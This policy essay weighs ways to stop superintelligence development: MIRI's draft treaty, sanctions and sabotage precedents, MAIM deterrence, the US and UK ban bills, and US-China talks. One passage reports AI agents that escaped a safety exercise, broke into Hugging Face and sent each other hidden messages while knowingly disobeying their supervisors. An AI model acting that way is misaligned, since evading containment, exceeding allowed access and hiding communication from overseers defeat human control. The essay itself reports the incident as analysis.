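MIRI's plan to reserve AI chips for treaty members could work even better than the ban on CFCs, because far fewer companies make advanced chips than made CFCs. But it has to start before a country buys the chips it needs. After that, a trade ban can only stop the country from adding more or replacing those that fail.

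Countries can impose export controls without a treaty, but developers can get around them by smuggling chips or finding more efficient methods. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek still surprised American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model, which it had developed for much less money than comparable American models.

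### Sanctions on North Korea and Iran

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after its first nuclear test in October 2006. Tougher sanctions in 2016 and 2017 banned most of its exports, and its sales to China fell by almost 90 per cent in 2018. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons and continued to produce material for more. In 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the UN experts who monitored the sanctions.

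Sanctions achieved more in Iran, but slowly. The first UN sanctions came in December 2006, when Iran had a few hundred centrifuges, and by 2013 it had about 19,000. In 2012 a European oil embargo and American banking sanctions cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half. In 2015 Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges in return for sanctions relief. Under the deal, it would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

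Iran therefore made major concessions only after almost nine years, and only when other governments offered to lift the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began breaking the deal's limits a year later, and eventually enriched uranium to a much higher level than before 2015.

### Sabotage and bombing

Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds. It destroyed about 1,000 of them in 2009 and 2010, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) puts at 11 per cent of those it could have hit. Some American officials estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. But Iran replaced the machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing in 2010.

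Sabotage can also provoke the state it is meant to restrain. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, and Iran blamed Israel. Within a week Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level yet.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started running. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made it hard for Iraq to divert plutonium unnoticed, though defenders of the attack say it kept Saddam Hussein from getting plutonium in the 1980s. After the attack Iraq began the much larger secret enrichment programme that inspectors discovered in 1991, and several Iraqi scientists later said the bombing had prompted it.

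Syria reacted differently after Israel bombed its nearly finished reactor in September 2007. Syria had relied on North Korean help to build it, and nobody has shown that Syria tried to build another. Most countries would be in Syria's position if they lost a large AI data centre, because they can't make advanced chips. China, which makes its own, would be more like Iraq or Iran.

An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme from the June 2025 strikes at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites again in 2026. That October the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged sites, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

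That suggests the attacks stopped work at the known plants for at least 16 months. But the agency has lost track of Iran's uranium stockpile. It also doesn't know whether the uninspected plant at Isfahan contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Without inspectors there, nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how long the delay will last.

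### What MIRI's draft allows

Article XII of the draft would let any single member take "protective actions" against a state that is racing to build ASI, even one that never joined the treaty or has left it. These actions could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member would need credible evidence that the other state was working on ASI or about to start, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

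The draft includes safeguards against abuse. A member that attacks must announce what it is targeting and when it will stop. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it can't use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules, but non-members make no such promise.

The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a member that went too far, although the United States could use its veto to protect an American strike.

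The condition for using force is also broader than it looks, because the version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at ASI. A member could therefore claim the right to bomb a data centre over a training run less than a tenth the size of GPT-4's. Even the members most opposed to the attack would have to argue that it was disproportionate, because the treaty would already have settled the developer's intent.

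### The veto and the right to self-defence

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and Article 51 lets a state defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. So the Council can't act against any of these five, or against a country that one of them protects.

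Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that states may have to defend themselves against ASI before any attack occurs. Many governments accept a right to stop an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack and may never lead to one. Israel claimed self-defence after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

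An AI treaty couldn't remove this obstacle. It wouldn't bind non-members, and under Article 103 of the Charter, the Charter prevails over other agreements. Members could arguably consent in advance to attacks on their own territory, but such clauses have a bad history. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to act in Cyprus with the "sole aim" of restoring its constitutional order. Turkey invoked it to justify invading in 1974, and its troops are still there.

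Supporters of an explicit clause argue that governments would attack anyway if they thought their survival was at stake, so written limits are better than none. Scher and colleagues add that a clear threat could deter a government that wrongly saw superintelligence as a prize. These are good arguments for warning other states, privately and publicly, but a government can do that without a treaty clause.

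A treaty clause permitting force could make a mistaken war easier to justify. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it no longer had. Small countries might also refuse to join a treaty that let the United States or China bomb their neighbours. A safer treaty would require trade measures and, on force, say only that members keep whatever rights the UN Charter gives them.

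Negotiators can do more to limit the veto over sanctions. Under the 2015 Iran deal, a complaint by one participant would restore UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could likewise impose agreed trade penalties automatically unless a large majority of members voted to stop them.

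### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that, even without a treaty, no great power would wait while a rival built a system that could dominate it or escape control. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, so neither would gain much by racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

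The threats would escalate in steps, from secretly degrading a training run to open cyberattacks and finally to attacks on data centres or power plants. Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, open data centres to some inspection and build them far from cities. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival had a superintelligence to use.

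Critics doubt that governments would have enough information to know when to act. AI Frontiers describes how the United States might mistake a Chinese stockpile of chips for a race to superintelligence when China was only preparing a national cloud service. The United States might also miss a new training method that mattered more than the chips. Each side would have a reason to attack first if it feared that the other was about to attack.

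Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these dangers come from the race itself, and that agreed inspections and warnings would reduce them. They are right that secrecy is dangerous with or without MAIM, but a standing threat of sabotage makes each mistake more dangerous, at least until the inspections exist.

The threats may also be hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that in 2018 the United States suggested it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might not dare to carry out its threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made secret sabotage impossible, only the threat of missiles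 would remain.

Even successful sabotage may only slow a project down, because developers can go back to the last good copy of the model. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* reports that its author took part in war games in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and never saw this halt development. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still useful, and that a rival would have to divert money from research to protection.

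The two sides disagree most about the threshold for acting. Hendrycks proposes acting when thousands of AI systems are doing AI research without people. MIRI thinks this is too late, and that a state could approach the threshold in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the final stage to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a threshold can be useful without being exact, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows precisely how the United States would react.

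That example is weaker than it seems, because a blackout is obvious, while research is being automated gradually. That automation has already begun, and no government has treated it as a reason for sabotage. MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which other governments can observe.

Mazarr rejects the whole approach. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one country total power. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect themselves partly by hiding and dispersing data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience over limits on development. These policies might make war less likely, but hidden data centres would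 make a treaty on training almost impossible to verify.

### From first suspicion to response

The country with the smelter would need at least four months to build its data centre, judging by the fastest known construction of a frontier site. Suppose satellites spot the cooling equipment two months before the chips start running. The government says the site will serve hospitals. The treaty's members ask to visit, and offer to let the country keep its chips and buy more if inspectors can monitor them. After a week without an answer, they publish the satellite pictures.

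By the end of the first month, the members have frozen the operator's foreign bank accounts and stopped sales of spare parts. They ask the Security Council for binding sanctions, but a permanent member with close ties to the country vetoes them. These measures put financial pressure on the operator, but it has already paid for the chips. Past sanctions took years to change a government's policy, and only one month remains.

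A cyberattack might delay the opening if an intelligence agency already had access to the site's power or cooling systems. If the agency had to start from nothing, the attack would probably come too late. Bombers could destroy the building within hours, but the members still wouldn't know whether it was meant for training or for hospitals.

Suppose they wait, and three days after the chips start running, an informant reports that the country is using them to train a large new model. The run has already used about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times MIRI's limit. If the country wanted only a model of that size, an attack would destroy the chips, but someone could already have copied the weights. If the country was planning a run of 10²⁷ operations, the run would be about half a per cent complete, and an attack could still stop it.

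With a limit as low as MIRI's, governments therefore have to respond to the chips themselves, before any training starts. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of today's AI, and because they think inspectors can monitor the chips instead. But a non-member can refuse inspectors, so the members' best chance to stop the smelter project peacefully would have been before the chips were delivered.

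## Deciding whether national law or the treaty comes first

A government that wants to stop a foreign project before its chips arrive needs other countries' help, and it is badly placed to ask for that help while its own companies do the same work. But if it bans the work at home first, its rivals may carry on without it. There are at least five ways to order the steps:

| Order | What it needs | How it can stall |
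|---|---|---|
| National ban first | A majority in one legislature and, in the United States, the president's signature | Legislators fear that rivals will carry on |
| National ban that starts when others join | A condition that officials can check | Every country waits for the others |
| US-China agreement first | Two leaders who want it, and inspections both can accept | One leader loses interest, or a trade dispute gets in the way |
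| Coalition of smaller states | A host government, and ideally the countries that make chips | The United States and China ignore it or put pressure on its members |
| Stages, from transparency to full limits | A timetable for the later stages | Governments stop after the easy ones |

### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement. According to Axios, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

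Their main example of why the country can't wait is from July 2026, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the agents worked out how to reach the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, including one that read "We should obey collective". Axios reports that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors' instructions.

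The sponsors picked these quotations, and a few lines out of tens of thousands may not be typical. The agents were also trying to finish an assignment, not overthrow a government. But the incident does support starting with national law. It happened inside an American company, and treaty inspectors counting chips would not have detected it. A national law on containing and monitoring agents could have covered it without any agreement with China, and could be much narrower than a permanent ban.

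The bill's international clause would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls. The new AI department and the State Department would pursue the agreements together, according to Roll Call. The ban and the pause would not depend on whether agreements were reached. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement.

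Some people in the industry support the bill anyway. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the most likely result of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. He had already called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

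ABC News said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, but bills that haven't passed lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Reason reports that Casar told an interviewer his "skinny bill" should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna has a similar plan. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban AI that improves itself, with criminal penalties, until the federal government had safeguards in place, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

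Trump can veto any of these bills until January 2029, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. An American ban before 2029 would therefore require either that Trump change his mind or that many Republicans vote to override him.

### The British bill and its duty to seek a treaty

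Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP propose a new law in a short speech. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.

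The government refused, though Figueiredo reports that it is considering narrower measures against risks to national security. In a written answer from November 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs debated it. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule usually wait behind bills from MPs who won debating time in a ballot, and once time runs out, a single MP can block a bill by objecting. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. Sobel's bill is more useful as pressure on the government, and as a text that a minister could later adapt, than as a likely law.

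Section 32 of the ControlAI draft would require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement that bans ASI worldwide, limits its precursors, and provides enough inspection to give reasonable assurance that members comply. The agreement should let other states join later and allow members to put pressure on those that don't. The Home Secretary would also have to host or co-host an international meeting of ministers every six months. The first annual report to Parliament would set out the government's negotiating aims and compare the forums it could use.

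This duty only requires the minister to try, so a minister who held two meetings a year and achieved nothing would have complied. The draft names only the governments of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as necessary partners. It leaves talks with China to the minister's judgement. The drafters should name China too, because no worldwide ban could work without it.

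The draft would also require the Home Secretary to have plans within six months for what to do if someone, in Britain or abroad, seems likely to develop ASI. Officials would have to rehearse the plans every six months. A government could make and rehearse such plans now, without a new law or a treaty.

### Would a national ban just move the work abroad?

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank that opposes the American bill, argues that China won't stop developing advanced AI just because the United States stops. It says a ban would give China a strategic advantage without addressing the underlying risks. Critics of national bans also worry that the banned companies would move abroad.

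The second worry is more serious for Britain than for the United States. Under section 38 of the ControlAI draft, work counts as British if a substantial part of its technical, computational or organisational steps happens in the country, so a laboratory in London couldn't escape the ban by renting chips in Iceland. But Google DeepMind could move its researchers to California, where its parent company already has offices and data centres, and continue the same work under American law.

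American companies would find it much harder to leave, because they would need another country with enough chips and electricity. The US government can also restrict exports of chips, including many made abroad with American technology. An earlier bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would have banned exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable AI safety laws. Such a ban would make it difficult to set up a frontier laboratory in a country chosen for its lack of rules.

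Export controls don't stop a rival from using chips it already has. Epoch AI attributed about one in eighteen of the world's frontier AI chips to China, so an American ban would idle or redirect far more computing power than China has. But if just 100,000 of China's chips matched an H100, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. ITIF is right that China could continue, but wrong that an American ban would do nothing about the risk, since it would stop several of the leading developers.

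Supporters of passing national laws first can point to the example of CFCs. In 1978 the United States banned them in most aerosol sprays, while the main European producers carried on as before. World CFC production fell for a few years and then rose again. But American manufacturers, who already faced limits at home, came to support a treaty that would also bind their foreign competitors, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

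The other case, biological weapons, is a warning. President Nixon gave them up in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention was ready for signature less than two and a half years later. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its own weapons programme. A national ban can speed up a treaty, but without inspections a rival can exploit both the ban and the treaty.

### Making a ban depend on what others do

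Some company leaders say they would slow down if everyone did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. A month later, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Amodei has since called a stop or a pause infeasible, which suggests he doubts that others would slow down too.

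A legislature could write that condition into a statute. Congress, for example, could pass a complete ban that takes effect when the president certifies that China has a similar law and has let inspectors in. This removes the fear of stopping alone. But it also gives each country a reason to wait for the other, and a president who dislikes the ban could block it by never certifying.

The European Union made a similar conditional promise on greenhouse gases. It committed to cutting emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, and by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never adopted the 30 per cent target, but the 20 per cent target applied regardless. An AI law could likewise require chip registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection immediately, and make only the ban on training depend on other countries.

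The condition can also work in reverse, so that a ban starts now and ends if others don't follow. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In 1992 Congress passed a better version, which stopped American tests for at least nine months, allowed a small number after that, and banned them from October 1996 unless another country tested after that date. Most governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in autumn 1996. When India and Pakistan tested in 1998, the American ban formally lapsed, but the United States did not resume testing.

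This arrangement suits AI better than the permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill. If the United States had already stopped for good, China would gain little by agreeing to stop too. A pause that ended after a year unless China accepted inspections would give both sides something to negotiate about. But China could do a lot of catching up in a year, so a president would need good evidence of how far behind it was.

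### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but the channel could be valuable. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the attack for an American one.

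The two governments also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Despite its name, the dialogue has no particular connection with a ban on ASI, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. He thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.

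On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, technology chief executives urged the United Nations to act, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). By early October, however, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

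Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a statement by Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding also restricts only how armed forces use AI, not what companies build.

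China publicly supports international rules on AI but is hostile to American warnings. After Amodei published an essay on pacing AI development, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Xi has said that AI will "always remain under human control", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). In 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. None of this commits China to a limit on training, but it would make refusing to discuss one awkward.

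Chips are the obvious thing to offer China, since MIRI's draft would give members access to them, but American policy is moving in the opposite direction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own industry, and that China was probably many years behind. If he is right, an offer of chips is worth more to China now than it will be once its industry catches up.

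Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A realistic next step would be for both governments to tell each other how many large data centres they have and what counts as a serious incident. Khanna has asked for slightly more, an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

### A coalition that starts without the great powers

The British letter calls for "a coalition of the willing", and smaller states have made treaties this way before. In 1996 a disarmament conference in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus, failed to agree on a landmine ban. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and 14 months later more than 120 signed a treaty banning the weapons, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

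An AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover the companies closest to superintelligence. It could still have more influence than the landmine treaty, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply machines, chips, memory and materials that every frontier developer needs. Together they could refuse to sell to any data centre that didn't accept inspectors. They are unlikely to impose this condition on the United States, which protects three of them by treaty and sells weapons to the fourth. They might well agree to impose it on a new laboratory in a country with no AI laws, which would solve much of the problem of developers relocating to avoid regulation.

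The G20 is a convenient place for Britain to start because it includes the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, but it works by consensus. On 1 and 2 September all its members endorsed principles that advise against new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. The ControlAI draft could fit that advice because it gives its powers to an existing minister, but an international body like the one in MIRI's draft would not. Britain would probably do better to use the G20 to find partners and then negotiate with them separately.

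### Moving in stages

Scher and colleagues suggest building up their agreement gradually, beginning with transparency and ending with the full limits. They also list steps that different groups could take now, before any treaty exists. Starting this way makes the first decision much easier, because a government that isn't ready to forbid anything may still agree to exchange information. Inspectors could also practise on a few sites before anyone's security depended on their work.

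The ozone treaties worked this way. In 1985 governments agreed to cooperate on research and share data. Two years later they agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 to phase them out. Climate negotiators followed the same plan with much less success. In 1992 they agreed to report emissions and aim for stable levels of greenhouse gases, but world emissions have risen by more than half since then.

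Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but it is very profitable and hard to replace, like fossil fuels. Governments could therefore easily stop at transparency. A better timetable would fix the dates of the later stages in advance and require a vote to delay them. It should also speed up automatically if something alarming happens, such as an independent evaluator finding that AI is doing most of a company's research.

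### How long treaties take

| Agreement | Negotiations began | Signed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years |
| Landmine treaty | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 2½ years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 (first American draft) | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4½ years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6½ years |
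| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | 2013 (first discussions) | Not yet | Not yet | 13 years so far |

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding, The Science Diplomat reported that month. The discussions began before anyone had invented the transformer. If negotiations on a superintelligence treaty had started when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and had taken as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty would take effect in late 2039.

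AI will keep advancing in the meantime. Even the four and a half years that the NPT took would be enough to make a fixed compute limit ineffective. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as MIRI assumes, a training run of 10²⁴ operations at the end of that period would produce a model that would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, it would match a run of about 3 × 10²⁷.

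Negotiations go faster when few governments take part and their leaders want a result. In July 1963, after years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks because they left out underground tests, which would have required inspections. An AI treaty can't avoid inspections so easily, so the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had very detailed ones, is a closer comparison. The Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in 1983. They resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and the two sides signed the treaty less than three years later.

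International law also lets governments apply a treaty provisionally before it takes effect, as Syria did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a month before it became a full member. The United States and China could do the same with an agreement on chip registers and inspections, while lawyers finished the rest of the text and the US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, decided whether to accept it. American officials would still need legal authority to make private companies open their data centres to inspectors, and Congress could pass a law granting it before the negotiations began.
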